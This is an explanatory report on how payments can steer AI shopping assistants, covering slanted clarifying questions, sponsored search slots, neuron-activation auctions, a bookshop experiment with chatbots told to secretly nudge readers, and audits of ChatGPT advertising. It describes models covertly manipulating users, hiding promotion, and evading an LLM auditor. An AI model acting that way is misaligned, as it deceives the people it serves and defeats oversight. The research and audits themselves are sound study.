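An operator can influence a recommendation before the agent compares products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests whether an agent can influence the recommendation through the question it asks the user.

One of its examples involves two pairs of headphones, scored out of ten. The source doesn't name every feature in the scores, so call the first one sound:

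| | Price | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Second pair | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

A useful question would be whether sound or comfort matters more to the shopper. Suppose the second pair's seller is paying, and the agent instead asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about sound may truthfully answer "comfort", because she cares even less about battery life. A recommender given only this answer will sensibly choose the second pair. On the study's scale, that pair is worth 0.525 to her and the first is worth 0.760, so her regret (the difference) is 0.235.

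Another shopper, who cares mostly about comfort, would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, which would be right for her. Because the two conversations are identical, an auditor who reads them can't tell which shopper the recommendation was wrong for, but can notice that the agent never asked about sound.

The experiment covered 40 invented cases with products such as laptops and tents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, picked a product. When the questions were neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when the prompt mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the agent to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the prompt told the agent to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid its rival's. Twelve of the 40 simulated shoppers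 ended up worse off, and none ended up better off.

A mild hint had no effect in the GPT-6 Sol study, although mild encouragement had a large effect on flight recommendations. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wu and colleagues' models had the sponsor information when they made the recommendation. In the GPT-6 Sol study, the hint could affect only the question, and the model asked about both important features in 39 of 40 cases. GPT-6 Sol is also a newer model. The study gives no evidence that any real assistant asks slanted questions, and its 40 cases are variations on one simple template.

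The study also shows how such steering could pass an audit. A language model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and judged every final recommendation consistent with what the user had said. As with paid places in a list, a swap test would catch the steering only if the tester changed the sponsor early enough, which here means before the agent asks its question.

### Where payment can enter

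A payment can affect a recommendation through the system prompt, the choice of question, retrieval, the order of the list, the model's training or its internal calculations.

**Retrieval.** The operator can leave out a rival product, or supply documents that make it look worse. In *The Illusion of Choice*, AI agents made decisions using a search system that had both corrupted sources and instructions to slant the evidence. Their accuracy fell by up to 28 percentage points. Because the experiment combined the two methods, it doesn't show how much corrupted sources alone would reduce accuracy.

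A sponsored slot near the top of the search results can lead even a recent model to buy a worse product. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, in an online shop that puts the products it prefers to sell in such slots. Without any such tactics, the model bought the best product every time. With the sponsored slots, it did so 63.3% of the time. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 of 60 trials to 48 of 60, even though the slots carried the "sponsored" label that had made models in ACES less likely to choose a product. The shop, not the agent's operator, gains from the placement in this test, but a retailer with its own assistant is both shop and operator.

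A company that makes its own model could train it to favour a partner. Training suits most advertisers badly because they want campaigns they can start and stop, but it would suit a company that wants to favour its own products for years. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents could freely choose which company's AI tools to build into a program, Anthropic's Claude picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex picked OpenAI's nearly every time. Codex mostly switched when told that the rival's tool was better, but Claude didn't. This may not be deliberate, since each model could have seen more examples of its maker's tools in training, but it shows that a model can favour its maker's products even when nobody asks it to.

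**Internal activations.** *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling influence inside the model. A language model has layers of small units called neurons. For each piece of text, a neuron produces a number, called its activation, and these numbers help determine what the model writes next. Some neurons make the model more likely to name a particular brand.

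To find the neurons for a hotel chain such as Hyatt, Yun and colleagues give the model several fill-in-the-blank sentences whose answer is the brand. They score each neuron by how much it raises the probability of that answer. They then subtract its average score for competing brands, so that neurons which promote hotels in general drop out. When a user later asks for a hotel, the software takes the k neurons with the highest scores and multiplies their activations:

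h<sub>new</sub> = λ·h

Here h is the normal activation and λ is greater than 1. All other neurons keep their normal values at first. Boosting many neurons at once can make the model repeat itself or write nonsense, so the software then scales down all the activations in that layer until their overall size is back to normal.

Advertisers bid for the number of boosted neurons. The platform offers each advertiser a menu of options, and the advertiser picks the one that maximises v·C(k) − p, where v is the value of a click, C(k) is the expected click rate with k neurons boosted, and p is the price. In an invented example, a click is worth $4 to a hotel chain. Boosting 50 neurons costs 25 cents and gives a 10% chance of a click, for an expected gain of 15 cents. Boosting 200 costs 50 cents and gives a 15% chance, for an expected gain of 10 cents, so the chain chooses 50. The prices on its menu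 depend on its rivals' bids, not its own, so it has no reason to lie about what a click is worth.

The platform sets prices to maximise its revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality. For this score, a language model estimates whether the answer is still helpful, coherent and relevant. This discourages boosts that spoil the text, but a fluent and relevant answer could score well while recommending the second-best hotel.

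Neuron auctions are a research proposal, and Yun and colleagues don't claim that any company uses them. Using them would require control over the model's internal calculations, which a small developer who rents a model through an API doesn't normally have. If a company runs its own model, the method would leave almost no trace in the places an inspector is likely to look. The system prompt wouldn't show the bias, and the product list would be complete and fairly ordered. A tester could still detect the boost by comparing the recommendations with it on and off, but would need the company's cooperation.

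## Whether shoppers notice steering

An operator that steers an agent's recommendations gains only if shoppers follow them. Shoppers who recognised the steering could ignore it or switch to another agent. Researchers have tested whether people notice by giving them a chatbot that secretly promotes some products and asking them afterwards.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US e-book readers to choose a free book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They preregistered their two experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The books came from lists of readers' favourites and cost $7.40 on average. Software randomly picked one in five of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", although no publisher had paid. Without any promotion, people should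 therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Neutral chatbot:** an assistant that suggested five books at a time. It put the sponsored one first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chatbot:** the same layout, with a system prompt telling the model to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never reveal this.
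- **Labelled chatbot:** a persuasive chatbot that marked sponsored books as "Sponsored". The researchers also warned people beforehand that it would promote some books.
- **Subtle chatbot:** a persuasive chatbot whose prompt told it to avoid raising suspicion.

About 400 people used each version. For people who reported bias, the last column below shows what share of the books they named were sponsored.

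| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Named the right books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than search. But the persuasive chatbot's commercial influence, in Qiu and Mei's sense, was about 41 percentage points, measured against the 20% share expected for sponsored books without promotion. The other books' combined share fell from an expected 80% to 39%, so their authors would lose about half their sales even if every reader was happy.

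Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used to run the chatbots, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, some models recommended the sponsor far more often than others. The prompts probably explain much of this contrast. Wu and colleagues made a polite suggestion, while the bookshop prompt repeatedly ordered the model to persuade. It also described the shop as an experiment and, in the persuasive and subtle versions, told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived. The 61.2% therefore shows how people respond to a chatbot that pushes hard, but not how often a commercial chatbot would do so.

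The experiment may also have made people easier to steer than they would be in a real shop. The researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, and every book was free, so a bad choice cost them no money. But a real advertiser could target readers likely to want its book, which might make persuasion more effective.

### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants were asked directly whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the favoured books from everything they had seen.

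Fewer than a quarter of the persuasive chatbot's users reported bias. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so most of them had probably spotted the real promotion. The search users who reported bias were barely better than chance at naming the sponsored books, so some people seem to suspect bias whatever they are shown.

Salvi and colleagues also combine the two measures into a "detection accuracy" score, which counts everyone who reported no bias as zero. The score is 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot and 9.5% for the subtle one. The 9.5% is easy to mistake for the share of people who noticed something with the subtle chatbot, which was 14.6%.

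Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. The subtle chatbot's users reported bias about as often as the neutral chatbot's users did, but they chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often than the persuasive chatbot's users. At least with these prompts, an operator that wanted to avoid detection would have to give up some influence over what shoppers chose.

These results weaken the argument that reputation will keep operators honest. For every 100 customers, the persuasive chatbot produced about 34 more sponsored choices than the neutral one, but only about 12 more reports of bias. Ordinary shoppers might notice even less, since nobody asks them about bias afterward.

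### What there was to notice

Salvi and colleagues then compared how the chatbots described sponsored books and other books. On average, the persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books. It used glowing language in nearly all of its sponsored descriptions and hardly any of the others, and it was much more likely to explain how a book matched the reader's tastes if the book was sponsored. It seldom made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

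The chatbot's treatment of the books without sponsors may have mattered more than its praise. It added caveats or warnings to these books far more often, and it gave many of them only a flat sentence with no reason to be interested. Conversations in which the chatbot added caveats only to books without sponsors were about 21 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than those in which it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Glowing language had no clear link with the outcome, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there was little variation to study.

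These results are correlations, because the model chose its tactics during the conversation, and a reader already leaning towards the sponsored book may have prompted different ones.

Few people noticed the steering, possibly because a lukewarm description could simply mean that a book suits the reader less well. The reader also never sees how the chatbot would have described the book if its publisher had been the sponsor. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can compare many conversations.

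### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

An earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested product placement by having 179 people use a chatbot resembling ChatGPT for meal plans, cover letters and tasks of their own. (This University of Michigan team is not the Tang and colleagues who tested false sales claims on recommender agents.) The participants thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertising, some saw brands worked into the replies, and some saw the same with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, making six groups of about 30 people.

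The advertising could be intrusive. One person who asked for help with a cover letter got a sentence about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. Products came up about eight times per conversation on average.

In the groups with advertising, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular. This was a sensible guess, since the ACES trials showed that models favour some brands without payment.

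About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising, and many told it to leave the products out. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise and complained that it had answered no. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* advises shoppers to ask an assistant whether commissions affect its rankings. An honest operator's agent might give a useful answer, but the bookshop prompts show how easily an operator can forbid its agent to give one.

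The same article suggests rephrasing a request and comparing the answers. This can expose an unstable ranking, but a shopper would need to repeat the test many times to rule out chance. Even if the same product kept ranking first, the cause could be a quirk of the agent rather than payment.

People who used GPT-4o with hidden advertising rated its replies as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertising did, partly because some of them mistook the product links for sources. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are tentative. The models are also old now, and most of the tasks didn't involve shopping.

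### Do labels help?

In the Michigan experiment, about half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, so the label couldn't help them. Hardly anyone clicked on it to learn more. Tang and colleagues report the number who did as both three and four, and as two in their slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*.

The bookshop's label was harder to miss, because it appeared beside the book and followed an explicit warning. Even so, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the persuasion was secret. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

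The label may still have had some effect. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of about 1. The comparison is also between two experiments run a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026, so their participants may have differed slightly. It is safer to conclude that the label worked much less well than removing the persuasion would have. Users of the neutral chatbot chose sponsored books only 26.8% of the time, a much larger reduction than even the 13 points the label might have achieved.

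About 60% of the labelled chatbot's users said they had noticed no bias, although the researchers had told them about the promotion. Some may have seen the label but answered that the recommendations weren't biased because they thought the shop was being open about its advertising. The question doesn't separate these people from those who never saw the label.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's arguments. This is plausible, because a "Sponsored" label applies to only one book and doesn't explain the chatbot's lukewarm descriptions of the other four. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

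Neither experiment tested a more informative notice, such as "this assistant has instructions to make sponsored books sound better". Such a notice might work better, but an operator would have little reason to show one voluntarily. Labels may still help shoppers who are already suspicious identify the right products, but a shopper who trusts the chatbot's reasons can choose the wrong one.

### A dollar or the book

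To test whether steered readers ended up with books they wanted less, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the chosen book or give it up for $1. They then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
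| Persuasive chatbot | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle chatbot | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences in the first column are not statistically significant, so there is no sign that persuasion made people value their books less. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. If people had chosen sponsored books only because the chatbot pressed them to, more of them should have taken the money.

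But conviction is a poor measure of harm, because the test only shows whether a book is worth more than $1 to the reader. Her regret depends on how much more she would have valued a different book. Suppose the best book in the list is worth $1.80 to her, and the chatbot persuades her to choose one worth $1.20. She keeps it, so the test records no loss, although she is 60 cents worse off.

The shopper also has to answer before reading the book, when she mostly can't judge its quality yet. Because the persuasion is meant to raise her expectations, an oversold book would pass the test and then disappoint her when she reads it. The researchers couldn't check for this because logistical problems prevented them from supplying the books, and they paid people the retail price instead. They learned of the problems only after collecting the data, so nobody's choices were affected.

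The stakes were low as well. In a pilot, almost everyone gave up their book for $2, which suggests that few people could have lost much more than that by choosing the wrong one. The sponsored books were also as good as the others on average. Many readers may have been nearly indifferent between the five suggestions, in which case steering them towards one would do little harm. The stakes are much higher when an agent recommends a flight that costs $750 more than a similar one. We can't tell from the bookshop experiment whether an operator that promoted clearly worse products would do much more harm or find people harder to persuade.

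The second column gives some evidence that people minded. The change was significant for every group except the search users. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book from the persuasive chatbot, 26 now preferred the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to a book. Most people stood by their choice, as Salvi and colleagues emphasise, but about one in six of those who had kept a book did not. They may have decided that the chatbot had oversold the book, or they may have been annoyed at the deception.

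Users of the labelled chatbot changed their minds about as often, even though they knew about the promotion from the start. This suggests that the labels didn't include everything they considered relevant.

### Attitudes in surveys

People say they are cautious about shopping agents, mostly about letting them pay. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (December 2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises a report by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators. One survey cited in the report found that 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Lewis Silkin doesn't identify the surveys or give the wording of the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

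EMARKETER's *Brands have a bigger AI opportunity in discovery than transactions* reports a similar gap in the US, where a survey by the e-commerce company ESW found that 47% of adults trusted AI for price comparisons and 24% were comfortable with AI-powered payments.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In the Shanghai Consumer Council's survey, most respondents had tried AI product selection, but few thought it accurately matched their needs. City News Service also reports a *National Business Daily* survey of more than 10,000 Chinese consumers, in which 16% wanted AI to handle tasks such as comparing prices and choosing products. People can trust an agent to do a job without wanting it to, and many try a feature without believing it works well.

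If the UK and US figures are roughly right, people are most cautious about letting an agent pay, but steering happens earlier, when the agent compares products. Shoppers can see an unauthorised payment on a bank statement, while a biased comparison leaves no such record. The 60% who would leave after one mistake could punish an operator only for mistakes they noticed.

### Satisfaction, trust and sales

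Customer satisfaction is weak evidence that an operator isn't steering shoppers. In the bookshop, the persuasive and neutral chatbots both scored 4.16 out of 5 for overall experience, while search scored 3.85. The steering made no difference to the rating, and people seem to have enjoyed using a chatbot. That would explain why they preferred a manipulative chatbot to search, which City News Service finds troubling.

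Trust scores can be misleading. People in the Michigan experiment rated GPT-4o's replies lower when the advertising in them was labelled than when it was hidden. An operator could therefore raise its trust scores by hiding its sponsors, and one that disclosed them might look less trustworthy in a survey than a rival that did not.

Sales figures don't solve the problem either. Companies often report the conversion rate, the share of visitors or conversations that lead to a purchase. According to Amazon data reported by City News Service, shoppers who click a "sponsored prompt" in Alexa for Shopping buy something 48% more often than those who don't, and spend 21% more. Like the larger orders of Sparky's users, these figures don't show that the assistant caused the extra spending or that the products suited the buyers. The persuasive chatbot would have looked excellent by this standard, since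 it nearly tripled the sponsored books' share compared with search. An honest agent sometimes has to lower the conversion rate by telling a shopper that nothing available meets her needs.

Returns are somewhat more informative, because people send back products that break, don't fit or differ from the description. City News Service cites Adobe figures in which 72% of shoppers who used AI assistants said they were less likely to return what they bought. Those shoppers were reporting intentions, but even a real fall in returns would reveal little about steering between decent products, because buyers rarely discover it.

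## What audits of deployed shopping assistants have found

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the system prompt or built the shop. Auditors of deployed assistants instead question the public version and record its answers. This comes closer to what shoppers get, but auditors can't see or change the operator's instructions, so it is harder to tell why a product came first.

### The same question, three times

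In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited ChatGPT and Google's AI services using questions that people had typed into chatbots (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). The team, led from Maastricht University, picked 117 requests for physical products from two public collections of conversations. They left out very specific requests, and the ones they picked were typically about eight words long.

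The researchers asked each question three times on each of five services: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the API for each, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They chose these companies partly because the EU has designated ChatGPT and Google's services as very large online search engines. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 answers. Most of the missing answers were from Google Search, where only 134 of 351 requests returned an AI Overview that the team could recover.

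To compare two answers, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two answers is the number of products in both divided by the number of different products in either. If one answer recommends headphones A, B and C, and the next recommends B, C and D, two of the four products appear in both, so the overlap is 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

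These results are for the three services the public uses. Each percentage is a share of the answers that recommended at least one product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of products when the question is repeated | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Gives a first-person recommendation, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
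| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

If every answer listed five products, an overlap of 0.178 would mean that two answers typically shared one or two of them, and an overlap of 0.421 would mean about three. ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question differed from each other about as much as from Google's AI Overviews.

ChatGPT was the most emphatic of the three and also the least consistent. Asking it again could produce a mostly different list, even though someone who reads "my pick is" might reasonably think its answer is settled.

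The true overlaps are higher than these figures because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Two answers that recommended this phone and the same two rivals would score 0.5 instead of 1 if they named the phone differently. The counting method could also distort the comparison between services if ChatGPT varies its product names more than Google does.

An OpenAI model classified the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with those of human annotators. For first-person recommendations, agreement was 0.776, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Errors of that size could hardly explain a gap between 7% and 79%, but the five-point gap between Gemini and AI Overviews in calling products the best is much less certain.

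Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily dishonest, since many different lists can suit an eight-word request. The team also used the websites without logging in, so the assistants had no memory of earlier chats. A regular user who states a budget and a purpose may get steadier answers, since in ACES clear preferences made agents less sensitive to irrelevant features.

The audit didn't test whether the recommended products were good. AI Overviews could be consistent because they keep picking the best product or because they keep making the same mistake. Telling these apart would require comparing the recommendations with independent product tests or with what particular shoppers wanted.

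### Why API results may not hold for the app

Most of the experiments on models used an API, so it matters whether an API gives the same answers as the app. Whenever the ChatGPT or Gemini website produced an answer, the researchers sent the same question to the matching API, usually within a fifth of a second. They compared the domains, such as techradar.com, that each answer displayed as sources.

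For ChatGPT, the website and the API shared 12.0% of their source domains on average, and 60.9% of the pairs shared none. For Gemini, the average was 14.8%, and 43.4% of the pairs shared none.

Chance explains only part of the difference between the website's answers and the API's. When the team repeated a question on the ChatGPT website, the two answers shared 26.0% of their domains on average, and two answers from the API shared 37.9%. An answer from the website and one from the API shared fewer domains than either of these pairs.

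The websites and APIs also displayed different kinds of sources. ChatGPT's website mostly displayed magazines and product reviews, while its API displayed more manufacturers' pages, such as nvidia.com. Gemini's API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube and 29.1 points more likely to display Reddit. An auditor who used only ChatGPT's API might conclude that the website relies more on manufacturers' claims than it does.

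But the researchers don't report whether the websites and APIs recommended different products, and two answers can name the same headphones while citing different reviews. The audit is good evidence that we can't use API tests to find out which sources shoppers see, but weaker evidence that the tests give a false picture of which products are recommended to them.

The cause of the difference is unclear too. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out users which model they are using. When the team asked the chatbot, it named the model they had chosen for the API, but a model's statement about itself is not reliable evidence. The website and API could differ in model, system prompt, search tools or all three.

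So ChatGPT might recommend the sponsored flight less often than GPT-5.1 did in the flight experiment, even under the same instruction. An auditor would have to test the app itself.

The assistant also shows users only some of the pages it finds. Through the API, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. A seller's page could have influenced the answer without being cited, but we can't tell from these data whether any did.

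### Favourite brands

Assistants seem much more consistent about brands than about individual products. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues put 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They collected the answers in March 2025, so the results are for old models.

The questions covered ten topics, from running shoes to universities. A language model wrote them to suit nine kinds of people, such as those on a budget and those who care about the environment. The researchers took five recommendations from each answer and counted how often the model's favourite brand was among them:

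| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100.0% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85.3% | Lenovo, 69.9% | Dell, 82.1% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |

These results are compatible with the low product overlaps in the Maastricht-led audit. One answer could recommend a Galaxy S26 and the next a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Those count as different products in the Jaccard overlap, but both are Samsung phones. A brand can also dominate on average even if the wording of a question changes the rest of the list. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites one audit in which different wordings of the same shopping request produced few recommendations in common, and another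 in which well-known brands won when the specifications were identical.

Rienecker and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Gemini favoured American brands. They measured this with

ln((n<sub>US</sub> + 0.5) / (n<sub>Europe</sub> + 0.5))

where each n is the number of times that brands from that region appeared. Adding 0.5 keeps the formula usable when a region gets no recommendations. A score of zero means that both regions appeared equally often. GPT-4o scored 1.12 for electric cars, so American brands appeared about three times as often as European ones. It scored 4.96 for laptops, a ratio of about 140.

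Europe has few well-known laptop makers to recommend, so the laptop ratio may overstate the models' favouritism. To allow for such differences, the researchers compared the results with outside rankings. For example, the ten largest running-shoe companies by sales include four from the US, three from Europe and three from Asia, but the models mostly recommended American ones.

That comparison is suggestive, but sales don't show which shoes are best for a particular runner. Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Nine of GPT-4o's top ten cities for a weekend getaway were in the US, and the researchers contrasted them with the cities that attract the most international visitors, but people planning a weekend away usually want somewhere nearby. A simple preference for the home country also can't explain why both American models favoured Samsung, a Korean company.

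Advertising in ChatGPT can't explain GPT-4o's preferences, because the researchers collected these answers almost a year before OpenAI launched its advertising pilot on 9 February 2026 (Seer Interactive, *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, 2026). If an auditor today found Nike in 86% of ChatGPT's answers about running shoes, the 2025 figures would be a reason not to assume that Nike had paid, but they wouldn't rule out payment, because OpenAI has replaced the model since then.

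### How often ChatGPT shows advertisements

For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts to represent people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per 100. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report a higher rate for requests for product recommendations, at 10% to 14% of sessions.

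Marketing firms have published much higher figures. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) found ads on 25.94% of 50,006 US prompts. *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026) reported 47.7% for US responses on 26 May, and *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (cloro, 2026) reported 51.0% for the week ending 3 July.

These figures can all be right because they come from different samples. The marketing firms mostly track questions that interest their customers, which are also questions that attract advertisers. Suppose ChatGPT showed an ad on 25% of commercial prompts and on no others. A firm that tested only commercial prompts would report 25%, while a researcher whose prompts were one-tenth commercial would report 2.5%.

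Even among commercial prompts, how often advertisements appear varies by topic. Deda found them on 37.68% of prompts about business and 12.76% of those about relationships. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* reports a rate of 17.8% for home and garden, compared with about 12.5% overall.

The rate varies even more by date and country. Garg saw the worldwide rate jump from 0.03% to 14.12% in one day. cloro measured about 26% in late May, under 1% by mid-June and 18% to 20% at the start of July. The July figure combines rates of about 50% in the US, Canada and Australia with rates of almost zero in most other countries. If Lurie and colleagues collected many of their conversations before late May, the date alone could explain much of their low average.

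The conversations also differ in length. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* reports that 66.3% of the advertisements appear after the second prompt or later. A tester who asks only one question would miss these. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* describes a test in which about one in five questions in new conversations drew an advertisement, so people who keep chatting may be more likely to see one.

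A user's income may also matter. Lurie and colleagues found that the odds of seeing an advertisement were 2% lower for every additional $1,000 of income associated with an account, which makes them about 64% lower for an additional $50,000. If a lower-income account had a 3% chance of seeing an advertisement, an account with $50,000 more income would have a chance of about 1.1%. This doesn't show that OpenAI or its advertisers target poorer people, because the accounts may also have held different kinds of conversations.

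The samples differ so much that exaggeration isn't needed to explain the different results. However, Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells software that tracks advertisements in ChatGPT and may benefit from making them look common.

None of these rates measures steering, because an assistant can rank products honestly while showing an advertisement under every answer, or secretly favour sellers who pay commission without showing any advertisements.

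### Whether the advertisements change the answers

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The sample ad in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* includes a note to that effect, and Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) quotes the company saying the same.

Other operators have made similar promises. Qiu and Mei surveyed company documents from May 2026. Microsoft says it puts advertisements below Copilot's answers, Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its related products, and Anthropic says advertisers won't influence Claude's responses. The survey didn't check whether the companies keep these promises.

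Outsiders can check where advertisements appear. All 12,974 advertisements in Deda's sample were below the answer, and Lurie and colleagues also found them clearly separated from ChatGPT's text. This is good evidence that labelled advertisements were kept apart from answers at the time, but it doesn't rule out unlabelled promotion in the answers themselves.

Outsiders can also check which topics attract ads. OpenAI promised that during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In July, Deda found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts and 28.76% of prompts about news and politics. These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the prompts were commercial and many of those about news concerned newspaper or newsletter subscriptions. OpenAI had also said it would expand advertising as its safeguards improved.

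It is harder to tell whether payment changes the answer. Deda checked whether the answer above each ad referred to the advertiser. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%.

These low figures limit how much payment could have influenced whether ChatGPT mentioned an advertiser. Even if payment caused every mention, it put the advertiser's name into fewer than one in twenty of these answers. The effect may be smaller, because ChatGPT might have mentioned some of these brands anyway. If it would have mentioned them in 2% of the answers without payment, payment added about 2.4 percentage points.

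An answer can also help an advertiser without naming it. Booking.com bought 62.57% of the travel advertisements in the sample. If ChatGPT advised people to use a booking site instead of contacting the hotel, Booking.com would benefit, but searching the answer for its name would not reveal this. It would be just as hard to spot an answer that left out a competitor.

The same question sometimes brings up an advertisement and sometimes doesn't, so an auditor could ask it many times and check whether the answers with an advertisement differ from those without. This test would miss any favouritism that applied to all conversations, for example if OpenAI had trained the model to prefer its advertisers.

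Comparing free users with paying ones would be less reliable. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, says that subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business plans don't see advertisements. But those subscribers may also have access to different models, so a difference in their recommendations might not be caused by advertising.

An advertiser could run a better test by turning its own campaign on and off on randomly chosen days and recording how often ChatGPT recommends its products. SE Ranking's advertisements got more than 97,000 views in about two weeks, so such a test is practical. Deda reports the campaign's clicks and sign-ups, but not whether ChatGPT recommended SE Ranking more often.

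If recommendations reliably rose on the days with advertising, OpenAI would have trouble defending its promise. If they didn't rise, the result would apply only to that advertiser during those weeks, and the test could still have missed a small or slow effect. So outsiders can disprove the promise more easily than confirm it.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't audit ChatGPT for subtle favouritism without access to its training data or fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. This is true for someone looking at a few of their own chats, but an advertiser who randomised its payments could detect whether they affected ChatGPT's recommendations without seeing the training data. The advertiser would need OpenAI's records to learn how the effect arose and whether anyone intended it.

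OpenAI's promise also covers only advertisements, not other business arrangements that might affect an answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements giving them real-time access to Reddit's data, and Reddit appeared in 35.0% of the AI Overviews that displayed sources. Google may show Reddit that often because people discuss so many products there, but the agreement gives an auditor a reason to check.

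Outside companies can advertise to the assistant as well. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 MCP servers, the outside services that supply agents with data and tools, and looked for advertising in the results they return. Unlike ChatGPT's own advertisements, these ads reach the model before it finishes writing its answer, so they could influence a recommendation even if the agent's operator earned nothing from them.

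Retailers' assistants need a different kind of audit. Alexa for Shopping draws on a customer's shopping history, so testing it in a fresh browser without an account would not show what regular customers see. Auditors would need volunteers' accounts or test accounts with realistic purchases.

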